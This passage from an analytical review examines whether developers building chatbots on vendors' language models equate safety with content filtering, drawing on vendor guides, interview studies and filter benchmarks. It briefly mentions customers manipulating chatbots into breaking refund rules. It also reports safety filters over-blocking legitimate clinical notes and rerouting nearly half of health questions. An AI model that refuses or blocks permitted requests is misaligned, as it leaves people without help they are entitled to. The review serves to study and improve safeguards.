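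| Pays for shoes that nobody returned | None, unless the customer uses a jailbreak | None | Adversarial testing; logins; human review |

Four of the five failures have no filter category of their own. The dishonest customer is the least clear case, because Gemini's jailbreak filter might catch him if he tries to get round the model's safety training. But if he only lies about having posted the shoes, his message will look much like an honest complaint.

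Programmers who followed all of OpenAI's guide would have a reasonable chance of finding the other failures. They would test typical requests as well as attacks, so they could discover that the chatbot refuses valid refunds. But they might apply human review only to refunds the chatbot approves, because those cost the shop money. A customer who was wrongly refused would then have to use the reporting channel, and may not bother after arguing unsuccessfully with the chatbot.

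Google's guide is better at helping the programmers find the failures that matter. If they interviewed customers, as Google suggests, they would probably hear more about refused refunds than about insults. The guide also recommends deciding how to handle each risk based on how likely and how serious it is. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 valid refund requests a month, worth $80 each, and wrongly refuses 3%. Thirty customers would lose $2,400 every month, while the filter might go a year without blocking anything.

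Neither guide deals well with the leaked address. Testing might reveal the problem, but the obvious solution is to let the chatbot open only the orders of the customer who has logged in. Anthropic's advice to keep the model's permissions as narrow as possible and withhold secrets it doesn't need comes closest. That advice is part of the guidance for builders of AI agents, which a later section covers.

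So the programmers could find most of what they need in the guides. If the shop's chatbot ends up with only a filter, the extra work that other safeguards require or the shop's deadline is probably more to blame than the guides' content.

### Who is responsible for what

Usage policies set out what people may do with a vendor's models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 model developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. These restrictions are legally binding, unlike a model card's advice against certain uses. The most common were on content and conduct, with 26 policies explicitly prohibiting misinformation or disinformation and 26 prohibiting harassment or abuse. Only eight mentioned medical advice. Klyman notes that the companies rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

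The policies may do more than the guides to make developers associate safety with harmful content. According to Klyman, vendors often remove prohibited content from their training data, and many train their models to refuse requests for it. So developers can see similar lists of content in the policy, the filter settings and the model's refusals, and those lists don't cover errors such as a chatbot wrongly keeping a customer's $80.

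The newest policies also regulate decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, housing and employment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk recommendations, including whether to approve a loan, and requires the developer to disclose that AI was involved. A bank's programmers would learn from either policy that safety includes human accountability, but the shoe shop's programmers would learn less, because an ordinary refund probably isn't high-stakes.

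When a model controls equipment that could physically hurt someone, Anthropic requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits on things like speed and force, whatever the model outputs. The shop could likewise build its $100 limit into the payment system. If the limit were only in the chatbot's instructions, a persuasive customer might get the chatbot to ignore it.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep some duties for themselves. They monitor for violations and can cut off a developer's access. Until October 2022, developers also had to wait for OpenAI's approval after submitting an application for review. OpenAI ended the wait that month and stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November, according to the policy's changelog. It now relies on automated and manual monitoring, which may catch a scam but is unlikely to detect a misapplied returns policy.

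Most of the remaining work falls to the developer. Google tells developers that "the onus is on developers" to apply its models responsibly. OpenAI calls responsible use "a shared priority" and promises developers moderation tools and guidance. Its *Business terms* are less even-handed, making the business customer responsible for all input to the service, including whatever its end users provide. If a dishonest customer types a false story into the refund chatbot, the shop is responsible for that message.

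Anthropic presents its safeguards largely as a way for developers to comply with its terms, and most of the safeguards help to find or restrain people who misuse Claude. A developer could follow every one and still have a chatbot that treats honest customers badly. Anthropic has good reason to focus on misuse, since it can recognise a request for malware but cannot tell whether a customer was owed a refund. Its documents make developers responsible, in general terms, for treating customers fairly, but developers may not accept that responsibility, just as app developers did not accept the duties that ad networks gave them.

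## What developers who build on other companies' models say and do

Gao and colleagues give the fullest account of how developers see their share of the safety work. They interviewed 16 people about building software on pre-trained models, surveyed another 86, and compared the participants' concerns with 874 reported AI failures. Other researchers have asked engineers, business customers and product managers who is supposed to prevent harm.

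These studies help distinguish between two explanations for a chatbot whose only protection is a filter. Its developers may think safety requires only filtering, or they may know it requires more and assume someone else is handling the rest.

### What developers worry about

Gao and colleagues' interviews covered each stage of a project, from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. They sorted the interviewees' concerns into eight groups and asked the survey respondents to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers then read all 874 incidents and labelled each with the concerns it illustrated. An incident could have several labels.

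| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Unsafe content in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
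| Unsafe content in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

Harmful output was the most common concern in the interviews, as the narrowing claim would predict. But interviewees raised an average of 3.5 of the eight concerns, and people who equated safety with filtering would have raised fewer. Asking about every stage probably drew out more concerns than a single open question would have.

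The survey respondents rated a list of concerns, and harmful output came second from last. The average ratings are close together, and few people will call a safety concern unimportant when asked about it directly. Still, the difference suggests that harmful output comes to mind easily but isn't what developers care about most.

### Testing, filtering and relying on other companies

The interviewees also described 15 kinds of safety practice. The survey respondents rated how often they used some of them, from 1 (never) to 4 (as a priority).

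| Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) | Average frequency in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| Refining the model or system repeatedly | 11 | 3.04 |
| Building a dataset for safety tests | 10 | 3.01 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |
| Relying on other companies to follow safety practice | 8 | Not asked |
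| Filtering inputs or outputs | 7 | Not asked |
| Looking up information about the model | 5 | Not asked |
| Working out what is sensitive for the product's users | 3 | Not asked |

Twice as many interviewees described testing as described filtering. The quality of the tests varied widely. One team checked whether the model's answers to some randomly chosen questions were safe, while others combined automatic scores with human review. One developer filtered the model's output with Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, and another wrote text-matching rules to remove private information, so even the filtering did not target only offensive content.

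Half of the interviewees relied on other companies to follow safety practice, often because they trusted the model supplier's reputation. Only three described working out who would use the product and what information would be sensitive to them, although Google's guide puts understanding the application's risks first. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little at the start of a project. The programmers of the refund chatbot would fit this pattern if they asked which customers it might treat unfairly only after choosing a model and building the chatbot.

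Collecting users' feedback had the lowest average score of the eight practices in the survey, at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents said they never did it. That average is still close to 3, which meant doing something regularly, but developers were reporting their own behaviour. Feedback is especially important for the refund chatbot because the customer may be the only person who knows that a refusal was mistaken.

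The survey leaves a gap in the evidence on the narrowing claim. To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Filtering fell just below that threshold, so they did not ask the other 86 participants how often they filter. Relying on other companies reached exactly half but also has no survey score. The only figures for both practices therefore come from the 16 interviewees.

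### The failures that reach the news

Reliability failures appeared in about half of the incidents. A typical case was a self-driving car running a red light, but a chatbot that misreads a returns policy would also count. Developers mentioned reliability less often than harmful output in the interviews, though they rated the two almost equally in the survey.

Irresponsible or unintended use includes relying too heavily on a system's output, as when an employer automates layoffs without human review. It appeared in 30.9% of incidents, and about half of those also involved unreliable software. Yet developers rated it the least important of the eight concerns. It is also one of the hardest to address with a packaged safety feature, because the harm depends on what people do with the output.

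Gao and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that developers pay too little attention to misuse and over-reliance. They may be right, but the gap is easy to overstate. In the survey, 81% of respondents rated irresponsible use as very or extremely important. A risk can also be important without being common, so a bank may reasonably worry most about a data leak that it never expects to happen. Leaks and bad training data are harder for the public to see, so they seldom reach a database of public reports.

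The developers also worked on different kinds of products from those in the incident database. Computer vision featured in 43% of the incidents but only 15% of the survey respondents' projects, and safety-critical systems were about twice as common in the database. Developers who build chatbots have little reason to worry about traffic safety. Gao and colleagues also labelled incidents only with concerns that interviewees had raised, so the comparison could not reveal hazards that none of them had thought of.

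### Complaints about documentation

In the survey, 84% of respondents agreed that poor documentation made AI safety harder to handle. Poor documentation tied with staff shortages for the highest average score among the challenges. Gao and colleagues use the term to mean missing or incomplete records of how the makers of models and datasets tested them for safety. Many model cards also leave out this information. One interviewee complained that published benchmarks often did not match the task at hand.

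Only four interviewees had raised the problem, so some survey respondents may have agreed with a complaint they would not have made themselves. Developers had similar trouble with company policies. One had to follow a rule against using "untrusted" software libraries without a clear definition of the word, and 79% of respondents agreed that safety policies were hard to interpret.

Developers who complain about documentation presumably want to use it, but Gao and colleagues did not measure which documents the developers had read. They therefore could not compare a developer who had worked through OpenAI's guide with one who had seen only a page of filter settings. Their results describe what developers believe but do not show whether vendors' documents produced those beliefs.

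The interviewees are also an unusual group. The researchers recruited 11 of the 16 by contacting 667 Hugging Face users and found the other five through their own network. Nine listed a PhD. They probably know more about AI safety than the two programmers at the shoe shop, so narrow ideas of safety could be more common among ordinary developers than this study suggests.

They may also have had more control over their models. In the survey, ensuring dataset quality scored highest of any practice, at 3.25. A company that uses a vendor's model through an API can check its own data but not the vendor's. With fewer options, it might rely more on filters, regardless of what its programmers think safety means.

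### Harm as the next engineer's job

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) offer a reason why developers who recognise a harm may still do nothing about it. They interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought that preventing it was the job of someone else, almost always outside their own team.

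Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. The practice has been standard since the 1970s and makes large projects manageable. The engineers seemed to divide responsibility in the same way. A researcher who developed general methods for improving models compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer whose pipes end up as gun barrels.

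An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the open-source framework he had used, and he believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Even people close to the end user passed responsibility to others. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users.

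According to Widder and Nafus, the ethical problems that did get attention were those that already worried the public and that a team could turn into a separate piece of work without slowing development. Narrow forms of bias and privacy met both conditions. One researcher working on military AI worried more about measurable bias inside a weapon than about bias in his customers' choice of targets.

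A content filter meets the same conditions, since offensive chatbots are a well-known embarrassment and a filter is a separate component. This is a plausible mechanism for the claimed narrowing, but it weakens the case against vendors. Programmers may favour filters because filters suit the way they already worked decades before any vendor offered safety settings. Vendors could still strengthen the habit by supplying some measures ready-made and only recommending others.

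Work that did not fit into a module often went to people with less status. One team had a contractor write its first model card. Such templates are meant to make the people who fill them in think about a model's limitations, but a contractor may leave before the team makes its next design decision.

Modular work did not stop everyone from acting. A group building a body scanner tried it on themselves and discussed how it made them feel. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easier to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into face recognition, which identifies whose it is. Widder and Nafus did not compare modular teams with teams organised in other ways, so they cannot separate the effect of modularity from the effects of deadlines or profit. One engineer said he ignored responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it.

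### Trusting the vendor

The engineers in that study mostly passed responsibility to customers and colleagues. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at ten organisations that develop, deploy or use large language models, and found customers passing responsibility back to suppliers. Some customers trusted a supplier's language models because they had trusted its earlier machine-learning products. One said, "we've built this trust, and therefore we're going to trust you", but admitted that this might be a bad thing.

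Such trust can easily be misplaced. Suppose the shoe shop has bought accurate sales forecasts from a software company for five years. The forecasts show that the company is competent, but they are almost no help in predicting whether its chatbot will give in to a customer who lies about returning his shoes.

Suppliers encouraged trust with research papers, contracts and statements of responsible AI principles. A safety guide could presumably also encourage trust in a customer who never opens it. In that case the guide would influence the customer without teaching its developers anything about safety, and improving the guide's advice would make little difference. Balayn and colleagues did not test the effect of guides, but their interviews make this a serious possibility.

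Suppliers trusted customers to use the models appropriately and perhaps to add safeguards. One interviewee described an "inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line". Each side could therefore leave the same problem to the other. For example, a model vendor might expect a shop to limit refunds, while the shop assumes that a model sold for customer service won't give money away.

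Reliance did not always mean trust. Some companies might buy a language model they considered untrustworthy because their competitors were buying one. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, the final version of the study, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) conclude that trust may not be achievable for everyone in the chain. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another. A developer may therefore use only the vendor's filter without believing that it is enough or trusting the vendor to do the rest.

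The interviews suggest another reason developers think of offensive output first. Customer organisations mainly expected a model to be accurate if only employees would use it, but they also worried about offensive replies if outsiders would. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees drew the same distinction. A rude reply to a customer can embarrass a company publicly, and companies can recognise that risk without reading a vendor's list of filter categories.

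Balayn and colleagues' evidence also has limits. Three of the five researchers worked at ServiceNow, which sells services based on language models. The detailed results come from the 2024 report, which the researchers wrote before finishing their analysis. They do not say how many interviewees carried over trust from earlier products, so the practice could be common or rare.

The chain may also include more than two companies. The shop might buy its chatbot from a software firm that uses another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 model providers and used public documents to find about 9,700 organisations connected to the AI industry. That total leaves out private deals, so a small shop's API subscription would probably not appear. In a longer chain, each company has more others it can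 expect to prevent harm. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 framework of AI unaccountability, lists such gaps in responsibility both between and within organisations, but it draws partly on Widder and Nafus and so adds little independent evidence.

### Product managers who look upwards

Engineers often see the product manager as the person who decides whether an ethical concern should delay a launch. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

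A more common problem was not knowing what to do. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team struggled because it was unclear what responsibility looks like. Third-party models made this worse. One manager complained that he could not tell what biases a model had or what values had guided its safety measures. Developers in that position have to trust some of the vendor's work without being able to check it.

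The most common step, taken by 46.9% of respondents, was to consider data privacy and act to protect it. 38.3% had asked about a model or its data to understand possible problems, and 30% had tested for bias. Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, and 19.8% had taken no action. Content filtering was not on the list, so this survey, like Gao and colleagues', cannot show how many people rely on it.

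These percentages are a poor guide to how teams build chatbots. Fewer than half of the respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. People could also qualify by using generative AI in their everyday work, and someone who only uses a chatbot for tasks like shortening emails has no obvious reason to test it with adversarial prompts.

Smith and colleagues report that survey respondents were about 14 times more likely to have done adversarial testing if their organisation had a policy on generative AI, but this figure is another odds ratio (14.44). A person with a 5% chance of testing without a policy would have a 43% chance with one, which is about nine times as high. Companies that already care about safety may both write policies and test their products, so the policy may not be the cause. The shoe shop probably has neither such a policy nor a specialist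 team. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company helped to recruit the interviewees.

Surveys of companies can cover far more organisations but reveal less about what developers think. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. They asked whether each organisation built its own models, modified other companies' models or used them unchanged, a distinction missing from Gao and colleagues' results. But they excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million, and respondents chose the relevant risks from a list. An executive may know whether the company has a procedure for testing for bias but not which dangers its programmers would name unprompted.

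### Narrow ideas or delegated work

Developers' own accounts give little evidence that they equate safety with content filtering. They name several other hazards and describe testing more often than filtering. This fits the growing awareness of responsible AI that Deng and colleagues found in their review of 161 studies. Packaged filters might still have a smaller effect, such as leading developers to overlook one or two hazards while still naming several others. The accounts can't rule this out because nobody compared developers who had used packaged filters with similar developers who hadn't.

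There is better evidence that developers delegate responsibility for safety. Half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees relied on other companies to follow safety practice, and the other interview studies describe similar habits among people in quite different jobs. Engineers also leave it to clients to deal with harm, and product managers leave it to specialist teams. A two-programmer shop with no specialist team or downstream client would most likely leave it to the vendor.

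Narrow thinking and delegation can each lead developers to leave out the same safeguard. The refund chatbot could launch with a content filter but no spending limit because its programmers never thought about fraud, or because they assumed the vendor had made the model hard to fool. A guide that lists more dangers would help in the first case. In the second, the programmers already know about the risk of fraud and need to learn that nobody else is dealing with it.

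A general statement that developers are responsible probably won't be enough, since ad networks told app developers much the same thing without convincing them. A vendor could be more specific by stating, where developers switch on the filter, that the filter neither checks whether the chatbot's decisions are correct nor limits its spending. The shop's programmers would then have to decide before launch who will do those jobs.

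## Testing content filters against recorded chatbot failures

A developer who leaves safety to the vendor relies on the vendor's filter to catch much of what goes wrong. *SITO* (2026), a test of one commercial filter, reports that independent evidence about such filters is scarce. The vendor of that filter admits in its model card that nobody has measured how often the filter flags harmless text. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence by testing ten moderation systems on conversations in which real chatbots had failed.

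### Failures paired with corrections

Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from social media, news sites and the AI Incident Database, which Gao and colleagues also used. They kept the 68 in which a text chatbot failed in a way that could harm the company deploying it and credible evidence showed all or much of the conversation. They then had GPT-4o draft better replies for each chatbot and edited the drafts. They intended to leave the users' messages unchanged.

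In one case, a user asked Meta's BlenderBot who is a terrorist, and it named a Dutch politician. In the corrected version, the chatbot defines terrorism instead. A good filter should flag the original conversation but not the corrected one.

The researchers sorted the incidents into ten kinds of hazard, only some of which content filters are designed to address. Misinformation was the most common, at more than a third of incidents. Replies that lose track of the conversation made up about 10%, as did "operational disruption", in which a user gets the chatbot to break its rules and, for example, promise free products. The other seven were damage to the company's brand, unsettling behaviour, encouragement of crime, violence and toxicity, discrimination, privacy violations, and bad guidance for vulnerable people.

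### How many failures the filters flagged

The detection rate is the share of unsafe conversations that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe conversations that it flags. The table gives both rates for seven of the systems, including two general-purpose models tested for comparison.

| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Detection rate | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) | False positive rate | Rate published under that name |
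|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Lakera | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% | 7.6% |

The last two columns differ because the published figures give the share of each filter's flags that were wrong, not its false positive rate. For LLM Guard, Le Jeune and colleagues divided its 35 false alarms by all 87 of its flags, which gives 40.2%. Dividing by the 68 corrected conversations instead gives the actual false positive rate, 51.5%. The mistake understates LLM Guard's false positive rate and overstates Azure's.

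LLM Guard also flagged more than half of the conversations with nothing wrong in them, so its detection rate is less impressive than it seems. Lakera barely distinguished between conversations with failures and those without.

The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude descriptions of the ten hazards and asked them to consider each conversation as a whole. This helped, but the list of hazards came from the same collection of incidents as the test conversations, which gave both models an advantage. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies, which may have made it less likely to flag them. Claude had not drafted any, and it did about as well.

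Another scoring choice favoured filters that check one message at a time, such as OpenAI's and Azure's. On the original conversations, the researchers credited these filters for flagging any message, including the user's. On the corrected versions, they counted only flags on the chatbot's replies. Flagging an abusive user's message could therefore count as a detection in the original but not as a false alarm in the corrected version, even though the message was the same in both. Azure's result also includes Prompt Shield, a separate detector for attempts to manipulate the model, so a developer who used only Azure's content filter might catch less.

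### Ten thousand conversations

Half of the test conversations were unsafe, but most companies' chatbots fail much less often. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations and 100 of them are unsafe. If the rates from the test held, three of the systems would perform like this:

| System | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
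| Azure AI Content Safety | 49 | 51 | 146 | 25% |
| LLM Guard | 76 | 24 | 5,096 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o with the hazard list | 90 | 10 | 728 | 11% |

The last column depends on how common failures are:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are unsafe, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. In the test, where p was 50%, 97% of Azure's flags were right. If p were 1%, only a quarter of its flags would be right at the same error rates, because there would be 99 safe conversations for every unsafe one. *SITO* calls this the base-rate problem and notes that security researchers have long known it from intrusion detection.

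If an employee spent one minute checking each flagged conversation, Azure's flags would take just over three hours to check, GPT-4o's nearly 14 hours, and LLM Guard's 86 hours. If the shop automatically blocked every conversation LLM Guard flagged, it would cut off about half of its customers.

The shop would probably see fewer false alarms than this, because the corrected conversations still contain provocative questions, while most of the shop's customers want to know where their parcel is. *PGuard* (2026) reports more realistic rates from harmless real-world text traffic, where several versions of one filter blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies.

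### How precise the rates are

With only 68 failures, chance has a large effect on the results. The 95% confidence interval for Azure's detection rate runs from 37% to 60%, and OpenAI's runs from 6% to 22%. This is strong evidence that Azure detects more failures of this kind than OpenAI. But Granite Guardian, another system, flagged 34 failures to Azure's 33, and a difference of one conversation is too small to show which of the two detects more.

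The false positive rates are even less certain in relative terms. Azure's single false alarm is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 7.9%. In the shop's 10,000 conversations, that would mean 26 to 780 false alarms. OpenAI had no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

These intervals also assume that the 68 cases are a random sample of chatbot failures, which they aren't, because publicly reported failures tend to be shocking or funny. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their collection as a quantitative benchmark. It supports the rough conclusion that common moderation services miss many publicly reported failures, but a company can't use it to estimate what share of its own chatbot's failures these services would catch.

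### What the filters had no way to check

Many of the filters judged a message without the conversation around it. A user asked Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, whether the Holocaust happened, and Tay replied that "it was made up". That answer is appalling, but without the question it could be about a film. Several of the other filters could consider only the latest exchange, so they could miss a problem that built up over a longer conversation.

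Most filters also have no facts to check a reply against. BlenderBot's claim about the Dutch politician was false, but the same claim about a convicted bomber would be true, and a filter can't tell the difference from the wording. Since misinformation was the most common hazard, this could explain many of the misses.

The filters also lacked the rules of the company that ran the chatbot. Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that some of the most costly failures fall far outside filters' fixed categories. The paper's test contains 543 conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke an organisation's own rules, with a median of ten rules per organisation.

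Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta that accepts custom categories, had an F1 score of 13.1% on this test. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and is high only when both are high. Hoover and colleagues then trained a filter on 40,000 examples of rule-following and rule-breaking, plus 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets. This filter beat GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, which shows that a filter can learn to apply rules it is given.

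A model given written rules won't necessarily apply them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that were given a specific criterion but sometimes relied on a general sense of what is unsafe instead. Some of the models blocked requests that mentioned a harmful procedure, even though the criterion allowed those requests.

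### Objections to the test

OpenAI could fairly reply that it never offered its moderation service as protection against false refund promises, which none of the service's categories covers. A score of 11.8% across ten hazards is little evidence of how well the service detects the harms it does list. The score is still useful to a developer who has installed only this service. If the narrowing claim is right, the test shows how many kinds of failure some developers would have no protection against.

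The way the researchers found their cases also biases the results against filters. Some of the chatbots may already have had filters, and failures that a filter blocked would not have reached a user or a newspaper. The collection therefore probably understates how much harm filters prevent. A fairer estimate would need records of blocked replies, which companies seldom publish.

Le Jeune and colleagues work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and benefits if customers conclude that filters are not enough. They published the conversations, so anyone can repeat the test, and also the counts that reveal the error in their false positive rates. Their choice of cases is harder to check, because another team might have kept a different 68 out of more than 700.

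A more serious problem is that the tests date from early 2025 or before, and both filters and general-purpose models have improved since. More recent tests can show how much better filters have become at catching the harms on their own lists.

### Filters in 2026

The broadest independent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026). None of them works for a company that sells guardrails, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped fund the work. In one part of the study, they sent 24 systems 1,100 harmful requests (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless ones.

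| System | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | 52.9% | 1.7% |

The best systems caught nearly all of the harmful requests with almost no false alarms. OpenAI's service did far better than the 11.8% it scored on the recorded failures, probably because these requests are much closer to the harms it was built to detect. It still caught only 38% of requests for help with manipulating people and 46% of those that would violate someone's privacy.

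Azure's results closely match Microsoft's documentation. Azure caught an average of 87% of requests in the test categories closest to the four harms that Microsoft's filter grades, and 34% in the other seven. It caught 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Developers could have predicted much of this by reading Microsoft's list carefully, but they might have expected wider protection if they had read only the name "Content Safety".

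Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, so their test is easier than real moderation. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a harder collection of 32,460 conversations from nine datasets. Three AI models labelled each conversation, and people settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. Nine unmodified filters each correctly classified between 45% and 77% of the test conversations as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard 8B, which scored highest in the previous test, classified 76% correctly.

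Further training on part of the collection raised most filters' scores to between 87% and 89%, but the improvement carried over poorly to two held-out datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 for unsafe conversations fell from 91% to 37%. Part of that drop could come from a different mix of safe and unsafe conversations, which affects F1. Even so, a shop shouldn't assume that a filter's published score will hold for its own customers.

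*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but could miss more harms of kinds their makers had not documented. Harmful statements without offensive words are also hard to detect. One general-purpose model in the study did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Vendors' own tests give more favourable results, but these also depend on the test used. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released a filter for reviewing recorded conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares it with seven other models, with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. Reflection's filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies, while the best competitors caught 66.1% and 65.7%. On several public benchmarks, however, many models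 had F1 scores above 95%, so those benchmarks no longer separate good filters from mediocre ones.

Limiting wrong flags to 5% of harmless requests can still leave a lot of wasted work. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 customer requests were harmful, this filter would catch 79 and wrongly flag up to 495, so as few as one flag in seven would be right. Ovalle and colleagues advise companies to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

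Better detection of listed harms does little to stop a chatbot from misleading a customer about a refund, and recent models still make that kind of mistake. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine of them on questions where several of an organisation's rules applied at once. The best model mishandled the rules in 15.9% of the tests and the worst in 49.3%. For seven of the nine, the hardest rules were those that make one step depend on another, such as when a shop must confirm that the shoes have arrived before it pays. The tests were designed to be difficult, so these are not everyday error rates.

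### Legitimate requests that filters block

A filter can also fail by blocking someone who did nothing wrong. If a customer seeking a refund writes that her new boots are killing her, a crude filter might treat the message as a threat.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a small language model with and without a filter called Jev in front of it, using 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 1.2% of the safe ones. With the filter, those figures were 2.4% and 10.8%.

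They then tried a less strict setup, which blocked only the prompts with the highest scores and checked the model's replies to the doubtful ones. The share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%, and the share of safe prompts refused fell to 4.0%. The safe prompts were ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo, so ordinary users would be refused less often than that.

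In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, argue that this trade-off is unavoidable and that stronger protection always makes a system somewhat less useful. They are right about adjusting the threshold of a given filter, where catching more harm generally means blocking more harmless text. Their argument is less convincing as advice on choosing between filters. In Waibl and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard caught more harmful requests than OpenAI's and Azure's filters and raised fewer false alarms than either.

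Hospitals have already had trouble with default filters. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service to summarise patients' notes at a group of London hospitals. The default filter classified some of the language as violent and blocked the prompts, so the team had to set up a custom configuration. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, the Azure filter blocked three of 200 emergency department notes, and the researchers left those three out of GPT-4's results. A hospital that left out blocked notes in routine use could overlook the patients whose notes contained the most violent language.

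False alarms can also change what developers do about safety. The London team might never have looked at its filter settings if the default had worked. Being blocked led the team to learn what the filter did and gave it a reason to relax the settings. A developer with less time might turn the filter off, which would remove the protection that defaults are supposed to provide under the rival view.

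Sometimes a vendor's safeguard overrides the user's choice of model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions on Anthropic's website during Fable 5's first days. The safeguard rerouted 243 of them (48.6%), including 32 of 36 questions about cancer, and cut off another 21 answers partway. It rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips but let Fable 5 answer the same question about high blood pressure.

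Anthropic had said the safeguard affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's covered every kind of use, and health questions contain many biological terms. Rerouting is also milder than refusal. Opus 4.8 may have answered the questions well, but the researchers did not record its answers. Anthropic later explained it had deliberately set the classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. An average across all users would still have badly misled anyone planning a health product.

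Testing one vendor's model is a poor way to predict which questions another vendor's system will flag. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same 500 questions, and Anthropic's safeguard had rerouted only 25 of those 95. A developer who switched vendors would have to test for false alarms again.

Wrongful blocking could matter more to the shoe shop than the insults its filter is meant to block. In the earlier example, the chatbot wrongly refused 30 of 1,000 valid refund requests a month. If a filter blocked messages at the rates in *PGuard*, and each customer sent one message, it would block another 37 to 50 valid requests. Messages about shoes would probably trigger it less often, but the shop can find out only by running the filter on old requests it knows were valid. The shop would also need to give blocked customers a way to reach staff.

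## Safety measures in shipped agents and products

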